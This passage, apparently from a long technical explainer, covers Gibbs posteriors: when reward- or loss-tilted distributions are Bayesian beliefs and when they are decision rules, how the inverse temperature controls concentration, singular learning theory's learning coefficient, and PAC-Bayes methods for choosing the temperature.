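As a decision rule, the Gibbs posterior is odd because it sometimes picks a hypothesis known to be worse than another. Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, gives no reason to do this. The utility of a lottery over hypotheses is the average of their utilities, so no lottery can beat the best hypothesis in it. McAlinn and Takanashi conclude that someone who applies the theory to randomised rules can always put all the probability on one best hypothesis, and must do so if no other hypothesis ties with it.

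The KL penalty breaks this rule. In the three-hypothesis example, tossing a fair coin between B and C gives a lower total than choosing either with certainty. A decision maker with these preferences values staying close to the prior for its own sake. The prior then acts as a default rule and need not express anyone's beliefs.

McAlinn and Takanashi argue that the penalty should be KL because of separability, the requirement that solving two unrelated problems together must give the same answer as solving them apart. Suppose a firm must choose a spam filter and a delivery route. Each choice has a good option with a loss of 0 and a bad option with a loss of 1, all with equal prior probabilities. Solving the problems together under a chi-squared penalty with η = 1 links the two choices, because the good route gets a probability of 60% if the firm picked the good filter and 67% if it picked the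 bad one. Under KL the probability is 73% in both cases.

Separability requires the penalty for a set of independent problems to equal the sum of their separate penalties. McAlinn and Takanashi prove that KL is the only f-divergence, up to scale, with this property. Rényi divergences also have it, but they are not f-divergences. McAlinn and Takanashi assume, rather than derive, that preferences take the form of expected loss plus a penalty. They also warn that separability is unreasonable when a problem does not split into independent parts, as with ranking losses, global constraints or interactions in a network. In those cases, KL is one modelling choice among several.

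### What a decision posterior gives up

For a belief posterior, the probability model fixes the scale of the loss, so η is one when the loss is the negative log-likelihood. For a decision posterior, η represents how heavily the decision maker weighs loss against departure from the default, and the analyst has to choose it by a separate method.

Decision posteriors also lack meaningful Bayes factors. In ordinary Bayesian inference, Z is a model's evidence, and the ratio of two models' Z values measures how strongly the data favour one over the other. For a decision posterior, this ratio can take any value, because adding a constant to every loss changes Z but not the posterior. In the three-hypothesis example, adding 5 to every loss reduces Z from 0.335 to 0.0023. Doing this for one model but not its rival changes the ratio by a factor of 148. McAlinn and Takanashi point out that programmers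 routinely add such constants to keep calculations numerically stable.

Subtracting each model's lowest loss would fix the choice of additive constant, but it would also remove the information about how well each model's best hypothesis fits, which is the most important thing to compare. McAlinn and Takanashi recommend comparing procedures by how well they predict data they have not yet used. Adding a constant to the loss does not change those predictions.

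### Comparisons and regret

For a judge's comparisons, the hypothesis is a reward function, and the loss is minus the log of the Bradley–Terry probability of each choice. The probabilities of the two possible choices add to one under any reward function, so with η = 1 the loss passes the test. The result is a belief posterior about what the judge values, conditional on the Bradley–Terry model and the assumed τ.

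At other values of η, the result is not a belief. At η = 2, a choice with probability p has weight p², so the weights of the two possible choices sum to p² + (1 − p)². This sum is 0.50 for evenly matched options but 0.79 when p is 0.88. Dividing each weight by the sum would give the Bradley–Terry model with τ halved, and hence a different posterior. Doubling η is therefore not the same as believing that the judge is twice as consistent.

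Policies weighted by regret give the opposite result. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) define a Gibbs posterior over policies in which the loss is regret, here the shortfall in expected reward. They take as a principle that probability is proportional to e^(−cost) and explain why Bayes' rule does not apply directly. Under their principle, recorded behaviour gives a likelihood only for the policy that produced it. They estimate any other policy's regret by reweighting each recorded episode by how much more or less likely that policy is to produce it.

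A two-button problem shows how the test applies here. A policy presses a good button with probability p and otherwise presses a bad one, which incurs one unit of regret. The recorded presses were chosen by tossing a fair coin. A good press adds nothing to the estimated loss, and a bad press adds 2(1 − p). Summing exp(−ηL) over the two buttons gives 1 + exp(−2η(1 − p)). This sum increases with p under any weighting of the buttons, so no likelihood matches the loss. More simply, the coin determined the presses, so their probability is the same whichever policy the analyst is considering, and ordinary Bayesian inference would leave the prior over p unchanged. The regret-weighted distribution is therefore a decision posterior, a recommendation about which button to press.

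### Conditioning on an optimality event

Reward-tilted outputs are harder to classify because of a prominent argument that they are Bayesian. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat the language model before fine-tuning as a prior over texts and the reward as evidence. They define an event, "optimality", that has probability exp(r(x)) for a text x, with every reward at or below zero. Bayes' theorem then gives π₀(x) exp(r(x)) / Z as the distribution of texts conditional on that event. A general β rescales the reward, so the event's probability is proportional to exp(r(x)/β). On this view, maximising reward with a KL penalty approximates the posterior. The construction comes from control as inference, a framework that treats choosing actions as probabilistic inference.

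Sometimes the tilted distribution is a belief conditioned on a real event. In Korbak and colleagues' example, r(x) is the log of the probability that x is inoffensive. At β = 1, the tilted distribution then describes what the model would write, given that the text is inoffensive. At β = 0.5, it describes what the model would write, given that two independent judges, each approving with that probability, both approved. The sentiment reward of Ziegler and colleagues does not fit this reading, because it was the log-odds of a positive review. Exponentiating log-odds gives odds, which cannot be read as probabilities because they exceed one for any text that is more likely positive than not.

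For most rewards, nobody has observed such an event, but we can always invent one if the rewards have an upper limit. Subtracting the maximum reward leaves the tilted distribution unchanged and makes exp((r(x) − r_max)/β) at most one, so it can serve as a probability. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) uses such a shift, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that it works for any bounded reward. The survey describes the whole framework as "computation, not statistical inference".

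The same construction works for distributions that are not exponential tilts. If the ratio of q to the reference is bounded above, we can define an event whose probability under each hypothesis is proportional to that ratio, and conditioning the reference on this event gives q. In the three-hypothesis example, event probabilities of 0.05, 0.37 and 1 for A, B and C produce the Gibbs posterior. Probabilities of 0.21, 0.74 and 1 produce the chi-squared solution, which is just as "Bayesian". The exponential form is part of the event's definition, and no data support it over the alternatives.

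The choice can affect behaviour. *Not all uncertainty is alike* (2026) defines optimality with a logistic function of the reward and compares this with an exponential one. With the exponential function, an agent's incentive to explore depended only on the total variance of its predictions, so the agent could not distinguish real changes in its environment from noisy observations. It did substantially worse than an agent that never explored.

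An invented event can also mean something different from what its name suggests. Suppose one slot machine is known to pay 0.6, and another has a fixed but unknown payout, which is 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise. The chance that the uncertain machine is better is 30%. Exponentiating expected rewards gives that machine a probability of 43% at β = 1 and 5% at β = 0.1. *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (2023) criticises control as inference because the exponentiated reward ignores uncertainty about the environment and can yield arbitrarily poor posteriors. It proposes inferring which actions are optimal from what is known about the environment.

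Korbak and colleagues also give an argument that does not depend on the event. Maximising reward without a KL penalty makes a language model repeat a few high-scoring texts, whereas methods that fit a target distribution without maximising reward work about as well as KL-penalised fine-tuning. They infer that KL-penalised fine-tuning works because it also fits a target distribution. They also think it is useful to separate choosing a target from approximating it, since either step can go wrong. These are good reasons to treat fine-tuning as fitting a distribution, but they would apply equally to a target that nobody regards as a belief.

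### When a reward-based update is a posterior

Papers from 2026 still often call the tilted distribution a posterior. Liu (2026), in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, asks how many samples from an environment an algorithm needs to learn this distribution. Liu's posterior is a fixed target that the samples help to estimate, unlike a Bayesian posterior, which changes as samples arrive. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, more carefully calls exp(r/β) a "pseudo-likelihood" and distinguishes the result from posteriors built on log-likelihoods.

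*Reinforcement Learning, Optimal Control, and Bayesian Filtering in Data Assimilation* (Hammoud, 2026) gives conditions under which KL-penalised control recovers a Bayesian posterior over how a system evolved. The cost must be a negative log-likelihood, the KL term must have the matching weight, the system's uncontrolled behaviour must follow the prior, and some policy must be able to produce the posterior. Some systems that fit physical models to observations reward an estimator for a small average error, which generally violates the first condition.

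When outcomes involve luck, the posterior can easily be one that no policy can produce. Suppose a safe action has a reward of −1, a gamble has a reward of 0 or −10 with equal chance, and the reference picks each action half the time. At β = 1, conditioning on optimality gives the gamble a probability of 58% and raises its chance of winning from 50% to almost 100%. A real policy cannot change the odds of winning, and the best KL-penalised policy gambles only 1.8% of the time. A language model writing a single answer avoids this problem because it generates the whole text itself. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) extends the equivalence to the full trajectories of language-model agents, but its proof compares distributions over trajectories. If an agent's environment responds at random, there may be no policy that produces the tilted distribution.

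Ortega (2026), in *Notes on the Reward Representation of Posterior Updates*, asks when a KL-penalised update is literally conditioning on a signal z within one joint probability model. For this to hold in a one-step problem, η times the reward of x must equal log(P(x|z)/P(x)), up to a constant independent of x. This log ratio, the pointwise mutual information, measures how much more probable x becomes once z is known. Ortega stresses that the match is an extra modelling assumption and does not follow from the KL penalty.

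The posteriors for the possible values of z, weighted by the probabilities of those values, must average to the prior. This condition is easy to meet when z records only whether a single invented event occurs, because the posterior for the event not occurring can offset any imbalance. It is harder to meet when z is a real variable. Suppose a chatbot's reference distribution makes polite and blunt replies equally probable, and z records which of two managers is on duty. If both managers reward politeness, both tilted distributions favour polite replies, and so does any average of them. The reference does not, so no joint model with that reference can produce both. The tilted distributions describe how the managers want the chatbot to reply, but they cannot both be conditional beliefs about how it does reply.

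## How the inverse temperature controls concentration

Whether a Gibbs posterior is a belief or a decision rule, η determines how strongly the losses pull it away from the prior. The effect is easiest to see in the odds between two hypotheses a and b, because Z cancels:

q(a)/q(b) = (π₀(a)/π₀(b)) × exp(−η(L(a) − L(b))).

In the three-hypothesis example, A has 2.5 times the prior probability of C, but A's loss is higher by 3. The posterior odds of A over C are therefore 2.5 × exp(−3η), so C becomes more probable than A when η exceeds about 0.31.

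As η approaches zero, the exponential factor approaches one and the posterior approaches the prior. As η grows without limit, the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses with the lowest loss, in proportion to their prior probabilities. If B had tied with C at zero loss, the limit would give B 60% and C 40%, because hypotheses with equal losses keep their prior ratio at every value of η.

| η | A, B, C | Expected loss | Variance of loss | KL from prior |
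|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500, 0.300, 0.200 | 1.800 | 1.560 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.381, 0.341, 0.278 | 1.484 | 1.568 | 0.032 |
| 1 | 0.074, 0.329, 0.597 | 0.552 | 0.693 | 0.541 |
| 5 | 0.000, 0.010, 0.990 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 1.549 |
| ∞ | 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.609 |

As the inverse temperature goes to infinity, the posterior's KL divergence from the prior approaches the log of one over the prior probability of the minimisers. For a flexible model in which one parameter setting in a million fits the data perfectly, this limit is only 13.8. *Generalization of the Gibbs algorithm with high probability at low temperatures* (2025) proves guarantees about new data that still hold in this limit when the minimisers have positive prior probability. If the only minimiser is a point on a continuum, its prior probability is zero and the divergence grows without bound.

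### Two rates of change

The table's columns are linked by two derivatives. The logarithm of q(h) is log π₀(h) − ηL(h) − log Z, and the derivative of −log Z with respect to η is the expected loss. So log q(h) changes at the rate

E_q[L] − L(h).

As η increases, a hypothesis gains probability as long as its loss is below the current average. B, with a loss of 1, gains at first because the average starts at 1.8. Its probability peaks at 37% when η reaches 0.54 and the average has fallen to 1. After that, B loses probability to C.

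Multiplying this rate by q(h)L(h) and summing over hypotheses gives the derivative of the expected loss with respect to η, which is −Var_q(L). The KL divergence equals −ηE_q[L] − log Z, and its derivative is η Var_q(L). In the example, raising η from 1 to 1.01 lowers the expected loss by about 0.007 and raises the divergence by the same amount. At η = 5, a step of 0.01 lowers the loss by 0.0001 and raises the divergence by 0.0005. The reduction in expected loss per unit of added divergence is 1/η, which is the Lagrange multiplier of the budget problem.

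A variance is never negative, so raising η never raises the expected loss. The variance does not always fall as η increases, and in the example it rises slightly before it falls. With rewards, the expected reward rises with η at a rate equal to the variance of the reward. Once the posterior is concentrated on outputs with nearly equal rewards, raising η further therefore increases the expected reward very little.

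Integrating the first derivative gives −log Z as the area under the expected-loss curve from 0 to η. In the example, the area from 0 to 1 is 1.093, the free energy found earlier. *Generalization of Gibbs and Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms in the Interpolation Regime* uses a similar integral to bound the error on new data from training losses.

### Units of loss

The posterior depends on η and L only through their product, so multiplying every loss by ten has the same effect as multiplying η by ten. If a delivery firm switches from measuring delays in hours to measuring them in minutes, its losses grow by a factor of 60, and it must divide η by 60 to keep the same posterior. With squared errors the factor is 3,600. We therefore need to know the units of the loss to interpret a value of η.

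Syring and Martin (2021), in *Gibbs posterior concentration rates under sub-exponential type losses*, point out that statisticians used to minimising a loss may overlook the effect of its scale, which changes the Gibbs posterior but not the minimiser. They add that putting a prior on η and updating it may not find a good value, since the location of the minimum carries no information about η.

### The Gaussian approximation

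When hypotheses are settings of d continuous parameters, the posterior often looks like a Gaussian. Near its minimum θ̂, a smooth cumulative loss is approximately

L(θ) ≈ L(θ̂) + ½(θ − θ̂)ᵀH(θ − θ̂),

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Multiplying by −η and exponentiating gives a Gaussian centred on θ̂ with covariance (ηH)⁻¹. The prior has little influence if it is nearly flat over the region where this Gaussian is large. Theorems that justify the approximation for large samples are called Bernstein–von Mises theorems, and Syring and Martin cite versions for Gibbs posteriors with smooth losses and a fixed number of parameters.

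The cumulative loss is a sum over data points, so H grows roughly in proportion to n. The width of the posterior therefore shrinks roughly as 1/√(ηn), and quadrupling the data narrows it about as much as quadrupling η.

Collecting more data and raising η both narrow the posterior, but only more data makes the estimate more accurate. Suppose we estimate a mean from n = 100 measurements with a standard deviation of 1, using squared error and a flat prior. The posterior is then Gaussian with variance 1/(2ηn). At η = 0.5 its standard deviation is 0.1, which matches the typical error of the sample average. Quadrupling the data halves both the posterior's standard deviation and the typical error. Raising η to 2 instead halves the posterior's standard deviation to 0.05, but the typical error is still 0.1. This mismatch is one reason statisticians have developed ways of choosing η from the data.

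For finite η, the expected loss under this Gaussian approximation exceeds the minimum by d/(2η). Each of the d parameters adds 1/(2η) however sharply the loss curves in its direction, because sharper curvature raises the loss per unit of distance but also narrows the posterior, and these effects cancel.

### Why the approximation fails for neural networks

The formula (ηH)⁻¹ requires H to be invertible, so the loss must curve upwards in every direction. In a neural network, many parameter settings compute the same function, so moving among them does not change the loss.

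A simple network with two weights multiplies its input by a and the result by b. If the correct output is always zero apart from noise, the excess squared error is proportional to a²b². It vanishes whenever either weight is zero, so the minimisers form a cross. The loss is flat along each arm, where the Hessian H has a zero eigenvalue. At the centre, every second derivative is zero. Large networks also have flat directions. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, gives the example of a weight matrix with a column of zeros, which lets the corresponding row of the previous layer's matrix take any value without changing the output.

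Flat directions make good parameters more common. When both weights lie between −1 and 1, the loss a²b² is below 0.0001 for 5.6% of settings, while the loss a²+b², which also has two parameters, is below 0.0001 for only 0.008%. Counting parameters therefore overstates how hard it is to find a good setting of the network.

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, turn this observation into a measure of complexity. Take a local minimum w* of the expected loss on a new data point and a small ball around it that contains nothing better. Let V(ε) be the volume of the settings in the ball whose expected loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks,

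V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1),

where c is a constant, λ is the local learning coefficient and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. When the loss curves upwards in all d directions, λ = d/2 and m = 1. For a²b² at the centre of the cross, λ = 1/2 and m = 2. Lau and colleagues also give the example w₁²w₂⁴, for which λ is 1/4. With m = 1, halving the tolerance divides the volume by 2^λ, so λ is the number of extra bits needed to specify a setting twice as accurately. A smaller λ means a simpler solution in this sense, even if the network has just as many parameters.

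### Watanabe's expansion of the free energy

The coefficient comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe built from algebraic geometry to handle models whose Hessians are not invertible. His main result describes the free energy as data accumulate. For a log-likelihood loss, a fixed η and a model that can match the true distribution exactly, it is

−log Z = ηL(w*) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded remainder.

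Here λ and m describe the most plentiful minimisers, and "bounded" means that the remainder is unlikely to be large however much data arrive.

The first term is η times the loss of the best setting on the data, and it grows in proportion to n. The second term, λ log n, is a complexity penalty. A setting keeps most of its weight only if its excess loss per data point is below roughly 1/(ηn), and the prior probability of such settings is about V(1/(ηn)). The negative logarithm of that volume gives λ log n and the third term, which has the opposite sign. The third term appears only when m exceeds one, as it does where the arms of the cross meet. The remainder accounts for the prior density near w*, the constant c, the effect of η on the volume, and random fluctuations in the data.

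With λ = d/2 and m = 1, the penalty is the (d/2) log n of the Bayesian information criterion, a standard score for comparing models. For an ordinary two-parameter model with 10,000 data points, this is log n, or 9.2. For the two-weight network with the same amount of data, the second and third terms together come to 4.6 − 2.2 = 2.4. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) describes the formula as a far-reaching generalisation of the Laplace approximation, which uses a Gaussian to approximate the integral Z.

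The derivative of −log Z shows how to measure λ. Replacing n in the penalty by ηn changes it only by a constant, so −log Z is approximately ηL(w*) + λ log(ηn). Differentiating with respect to η gives

E_q[L] ≈ L(w*) + λ/η.

The Gaussian result d/(2η) is the special case λ = d/2. We can therefore estimate λ by drawing parameters from a Gibbs posterior near w* and multiplying their average excess loss by η. Lau and colleagues do this at η = 1/log n, a value Watanabe had used to estimate the free energy. They draw the samples by gradient descent with added Gaussian noise and a pull towards w* that keeps the samples nearby. They found the estimates accurate on linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, where the correct value is known from theory. Calculating λ by hand is feasible only for small models, although *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*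 (2026) derives an upper bound on λ for one simple architecture.

### Jumps between regions

The expansion also holds in a neighbourhood of each minimum, with that neighbourhood's own loss and λ. The posterior odds between two neighbourhoods are the exponential of the difference in their free energies, so a simple neighbourhood can have higher posterior probability than a more accurate one.

Suppose a simple region has an average loss of 0.11 per data point and λ = 2, while a complex region has an average loss of 0.10 and λ = 10. With η = 1 and the bounded terms ignored, the log-odds in favour of the complex region are

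0.01n − 8 log n.

At 5,000 data points this is −18, so almost all the probability is in the simple region. At 10,000 it is +26, and almost all the probability is in the complex region. The two regions are equally probable at about 7,100 points. The simple region has about 99% of the probability at 6,600 points and the complex region has about 99% at 7,600, so about 1,000 extra points shift nearly all of it. The shift occurs because the accuracy advantage grows in proportion to n, while the complexity penalty grows only as log n.

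Raising η can cause the same jump without new data. Doubling η halves the number of points at the crossover, to about 3,550, because η and n enter the free energy near each minimum as the product ηn. The bounded terms shift these figures. If those terms differed by one unit between the regions, the first crossover would move by about 110 points.

If the two regions fit equally well, no crossover occurs and λ determines which is more probable, as *Patterning* (2026) emphasises. The odds in favour of the simpler region grow roughly as n raised to the difference in λ. With a difference of one half, 10,000 data points give odds of about 100 to 1.

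These results describe a posterior, but engineers train networks by gradient descent, which does not sample from one. Levine calls it a central open question whether the same geometry predicts where gradient descent ends up. The evidence so far is suggestive. Lau and colleagues found that larger steps, smaller batches and stronger momentum each lowered an image classifier's estimated coefficient and raised its accuracy on test images, even though most of the training losses fell to zero. Levine also reports that the estimated coefficient of small networks jumps at particular moments in training, and Elliott and colleagues looked for such jumps in reinforcement learning. However, the theorem predicts a jump as the sample size grows, not as training proceeds, and gradient descent could produce jumps during training through some other mechanism.

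### How fast the posterior finds the best parameter

A narrow posterior is useful only if it is close to θ*, the parameter with the lowest expected loss on new data. Syring and Martin study how quickly a Gibbs posterior concentrates around θ*. It concentrates at rate ε_n if the posterior probability of being more than a large multiple of ε_n from θ* goes to zero as the sample size n grows.

Their main condition concerns the weight of a bad parameter relative to θ* on a single data point. For every θ more than δ from θ*, they require

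E[exp(−η(ℓ_θ − ℓ_θ*))] < exp(−Kηδ^r),

where ℓ_θ is the loss on one point and K and r are positive constants, with r usually equal to 2. Since the data points are independent, the average weight after n points is the nth power of the left-hand side, so it shrinks exponentially.

When the inverse temperature η is large, a predictor with higher average loss can still gain relative weight on average, because exponentiation magnifies the effect of lucky results. Suppose two spam filters disagree on some emails and the better one is right about 60% of those. Each disagreement multiplies the worse filter's relative weight by e^(−η) with probability 0.6 and by e^η with probability 0.4. The average factor is 0.98 at η = 0.2 and 1.31 at η = 1, and it exceeds one once η is above about 0.41. With only these two filters, the weight would still concentrate on the better one at any positive η, given enough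 data. With a vast number of poor filters, some will do well on the sample by chance, and a large η can give those most of the weight.

The ceiling on η depends on how noisy the losses are. If the excess loss is Gaussian and its variance is at most c times its mean, the condition holds for η below 2/c. Syring and Martin note that analysts can seldom work out c, so they prove a version of the theorem in which η shrinks slowly as data accumulate. η then eventually falls below any ceiling, and the slow shrinkage has a negligible effect on the concentration rate. Some harder problems need η to shrink faster.

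The other condition is that the prior gives enough probability to parameters whose excess loss has a small mean and variance. When both conditions hold in a smooth problem with a fixed number of parameters, the posterior concentrates at the rate 1/√n, the best that ordinary estimators achieve. Doing without a probability model therefore doesn't slow the rate, though it may increase the error by a constant factor. The usual loss for estimating quantiles generally fails the first condition, and Syring and Martin treat it with a modified argument.

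A ceiling on η guards against overfitting, but η also has to be large enough for a random draw to land near θ*. Ramsay, Jagannath and Chenouri (2022), in *Differentially private multivariate medians*, studied this problem for estimates that protect the privacy of people in a dataset. Differential privacy requires that replacing one person's record change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. Drawing the result from a Gibbs posterior meets this requirement if η is small enough. For one standard median of points in many dimensions, η = ε/2 suffices.

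Their bound on the probability of missing the true median by more than t has two parts. One comes from having finite data and would remain even if η were infinite. The other comes from drawing at random, and is at most

exp(ψ − ηnα(t)/2).

Here α(t) is the gap in expected score between the best point and any point more than t away, and ψ measures how little prior probability lies close to the best point. A draw is reliable once ηn is well above 2ψ/α(t). In d dimensions ψ is typically d times a logarithm, so ηn must be of order d/α(t), up to a logarithmic factor. The Gaussian approximation gives the same dependence on d and α(t), since setting its typical squared distance from the centre to t² gives ηn = d/(2α(t)).

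For Gaussian data, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the error from finite data is √(d/n) and the error from the random draw is d/(nε). With 100 dimensions and ε = 0.5, the error from the random draw is smaller once there are more than 400 data points. Beyond that, a larger η would reduce privacy and barely improve accuracy. Ramsay, Jagannath and Chenouri (2025), in *An Elementary Concentration Bound for Gibbs Measures Arising in Statistical Learning Theory*, extend the inequality to a wider class of Gibbs distributions and derive how large η must be for draws to fall within a chosen distance of the best parameter. They also show that a much smaller η would not be enough. Their applications include robust regression and the recovery of a hidden signal from a noisy matrix.

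Neither approach makes full use of the flat directions in a neural network. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* does so by combining a finite-sample guarantee with Watanabe's λ. If the noise in the excess loss satisfies a condition like the one above, with constant c, then with probability at least 1 − δ the posterior's average excess loss on a new data point is at most

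2 / ((1 − ηc/2) ηn) × [λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + log(2/δ) + C],

where C does not depend on n. The bound becomes useless as η approaches 2/c, the same ceiling as before, and also as η approaches zero. The first factor is smallest at η = 1/c. Compared with the asymptotic excess λ/(ηn) on the training data, the guarantee for new data is larger by a factor of about log n and a constant.

λ can be much smaller than half the number of parameters. For example, an analyst might fill in a table of ratings by 1,000 users of 50 items, where the true table has rank 2, meaning that two hidden factors explain all the ratings. If the analyst allows for ten factors, the model has 10,500 parameters. Half that number is 5,250, but the paper's formula gives λ = 1,240. For networks of ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise, λ is at most half the number of parameters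 in the smallest network that could produce the true function, however large the fitted network is.

Two features limit what the bound guarantees in practice. First, for the ratings table, the paper bounds C only by a term of order 10² × 1,050 times a logarithm, which is over a million before including an unspecified constant factor. The term λ log n is about 12,000 at 20,000 ratings, so C could be much larger. Second, the permitted range of η is narrow. For squared error with noise of variance 1 and predictions between −1 and 1, the paper's constant is c = 36, so η must stay below 0.056. The ordinary Bayesian posterior for Gaussian noise corresponds to η = 0.5, nine times the limit.

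## Choosing the inverse temperature

Coherent updating is possible at every positive η, so choosing a value requires some other criterion. Perrotta (2020), in *Practical Calibration of the Temperature Parameter in Gibbs Posteriors*, shows that two obvious methods fail. Raising η never raises the average loss on the data used to compute the posterior, so minimising that loss selects the largest η allowed. Minimising ηE_q[L(h)] + KL(q ‖ π₀) over both η and q selects η = 0 and returns the prior, because with nonnegative losses the total cannot fall below zero and equals zero at that choice.

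Which methods work for choosing the inverse temperature η depends on what people want from the posterior. The maker of a spam filter wants few mistakes on future email, while a medical researcher may care more that a 95% interval contains the true value 95% of the time. On the same data, these aims can require values of η that differ by a factor of three.

### A guarantee on future mistakes

Write R(h) for the risk of h, its expected loss on a new data point. Suppose that losses lie between 0 and 1, that the n data points are independent, and that the analyst fixes the prior and a positive number λ before seeing them. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every distribution q satisfies

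E_q[R(h)] ≤ E_q[L(h)/n] + (KL(q ‖ π₀) + log(1/δ))/λ + λ/(8n).

This is a PAC-Bayes bound (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). The proof starts, as Alquier does, from Hoeffding's inequality: for a single hypothesis, the average of exp(λ(R(h) − L(h)/n)) over possible datasets is at most exp(λ²/(8n)). The same bound holds after averaging over hypotheses drawn from the prior. By Markov's inequality, that prior average is at most exp(λ²/(8n))/δ on all but a fraction δ of datasets. The Donsker–Varadhan formula then gives a bound on the average gap for every q, as described earlier. Pitas and Arbel (2023), in *The Fine Print on Tempered Posteriors*, give the argument for general losses, where a more complicated term replaces λ/(8n).

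Only the first two terms on the right involve q. With η = λ/n, n times their sum equals the objective J(q) plus a constant, so the Gibbs posterior minimizes the bound for any fixed λ. *Quantifying the Value of Privileged Information Using a PAC-Bayesian Approach* (2026) proves the same result for a different bound, due to Catoni.

The choice of λ balances the last two terms. If K stands for KL(q ‖ π₀) + log(1/δ), their sum K/λ + λ/(8n) is smallest at λ = √(8nK), where the sum equals √(K/(2n)). For a given K, λ therefore grows as √n and η shrinks as 1/√n.

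Suppose a company tests 150 spam filters, with equal prior probabilities, on 10,000 emails. Any distribution over the filters has a KL divergence of at most log 150 from the uniform prior, so with δ = 0.05, K is at most log 150 + log 20, or 8.0. The company can therefore fix λ = 800 in advance, which gives η = 0.08. If the best filter mislabels 10% of the test emails, the company can be 95% confident that a filter drawn from the Gibbs posterior has an average error rate of at most 12% on new email. Each extra mistake reduces a filter's relative weight by only about 8%, but a filter that mislabels 11% of the emails has made 100 more mistakes than the best one and has about 1/3,000 of its weight.

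At η = 1 the term λ/(8n) alone is 0.125, and the guarantee weakens to about 23%. The filters drawn at η = 1 may still be excellent. The bound covers the worst case for independent data with losses in the given range, so the η that minimizes the bound need not be the η with the lowest actual risk.

### When η can stay constant

A constant η, with λ of order n, is safe when luck seldom makes a bad hypothesis look good. De Heide, Kirichenko and colleagues (2020), in *Safe-Bayesian Generalized Linear Regression*, use a weaker version of Syring and Martin's condition, called the central condition. It holds at η̄ if, for every h,

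E[exp(−η̄(ℓ_h − ℓ_h*))] ≤ 1,

where h* is the best hypothesis. Any constant η below η̄ then makes the posterior concentrate around h*, at a speed that depends on how much prior probability lies near h*.

For the earlier pair of spam filters, the ceiling η̄ is 0.41. If the better filter is right on only 51% of their disagreements instead of 60%, η̄ falls to 0.04. In general, if the better filter is right on a fraction 1/2 + γ of the disagreements, η̄ is about 4γ. When γ is of order 1/√n, η must therefore also be of order 1/√n, as in the general-purpose bound.

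De Heide and colleagues show that the central condition holds for any η̄ up to 1 when the loss is a negative log-likelihood and the model is correct. It also holds for some positive η̄ in generalised linear models, such as linear and logistic regression, even if the model describes the noise badly, provided the outcome has exponentially small tails. The paper relates η̄ to the variance of the data. For a model with d parameters, the guaranteed error then shrinks roughly as (d/n) log n. Some papers fix the constant in advance. For example, *Robust Bayesian Inference via Variational Approximations of Generalized Rho-Posteriors* (2026) sets λ = n/8 to get explicit constants in its bound.

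The gain can be large. In the company's case, √(K/(2n)) is 0.02, while a constant η gives a margin of order K/n, which is 0.0008.

### The cost of tuning λ on the same data

The company could fix λ early because it had a limit on K. With a continuum of hypotheses there may be no such limit, and the bound's guarantee does not cover computing it for many values of λ and reporting the lowest result. For each λ the bound fails on up to 5% of datasets, but these can be different datasets for different values of λ, so picking the lowest figure relies on all the bounds holding at once. *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (2026) warns against taking this minimum silently and lists legitimate alternatives, including a finite grid of values and a prior over λ.

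Choosing λ from a grid after seeing the results weakens the guarantee only slightly. *More PAC-Bayes bounds* (2023) describes a grid of the powers of e between 1 and n, which has ten values when n = 10,000. Allowing each value a failure probability of 0.005 keeps the total at 0.05 and raises K from 8.0 to 10.3. The company's guarantee is then 12.3% instead of 12%. A similar calculation can set a KL budget from the amount of preference data.

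### Plain Bayes with noisy labels

The bound shows that a large η is hard to vouch for. Zhu, Ohannessian and Srebro (2026), in *Overfitting and Generalizing with (PAC) Bayesian Prediction in Noisy Binary Classification*, prove that it can do real harm. They study the rule that minimises

nH(r_q) + λ KL(q ‖ π₀),

where r_q is the average training error under q. H(r) is the binary entropy, the number of bits per label needed to record which labels a predictor got wrong if it errs at rate r. Their λ multiplies the KL divergence, so here a large λ means a small η. The solution is a Gibbs posterior with η = log((1 − r)/r)/λ, where r is the posterior's own training error. At λ = 1 it is the Bayesian posterior for a model in which noise flips every label with the same probability, once the analyst has estimated that probability from the data.

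Even when one predictor has a true error of 10% and a reasonable prior probability, the posterior at λ = 1 can settle on predictors with errors of nearly 28%, however much data arrives. The proof adds an infinite list of bad predictors, each wrong on, say, 25% of cases, with prior probabilities that fall slowly down the list. A bad predictor labels all n cases correctly by luck with probability 0.75ⁿ, so one of the first (4/3)ⁿ or so probably will. Because its prior probability is low, encoding this lucky predictor takes about 0.415 bits per label. Encoding the good predictor takes almost no bits per label, but recording its mistakes takes H(0.1) = 0.469, so the posterior favors the lucky one. The two totals are equal when the bad predictors' true error is 1 − 2^(−0.469), or 27.7%.

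Any fixed λ leaves excess error in the worst case. If λ grows with n, but more slowly than n/log n, the limiting error falls to that of the good predictor. The best growth rate is about √n, which makes η shrink as 1/√n, as in the PAC-Bayes bound. Too small a λ is much worse than λ = 1. *Quantifying Overfitting along the Regularization Path for Two-Part-Code MDL in Supervised Classification* (Zhu and Srebro, 2025) shows this in the earlier version of the theory, for rules that pick a single hypothesis. Once λ is below 0.469, the existence of a predictor with 10% error no longer guarantees that the chosen hypothesis does better than guessing.

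A better prior on the flip probability does not help if it stays fixed as the sample grows. Full Bayesian inference, which averages over the flip probability instead of estimating it, fails on the same examples. Zhu and colleagues leave open whether a growing λ would fix this. Their examples show that no amount of data is guaranteed to make η = 1 safe, but because they are built to be hard, they do not show that Bayesian classifiers usually overfit this badly.

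### Scoring predictions in sequence

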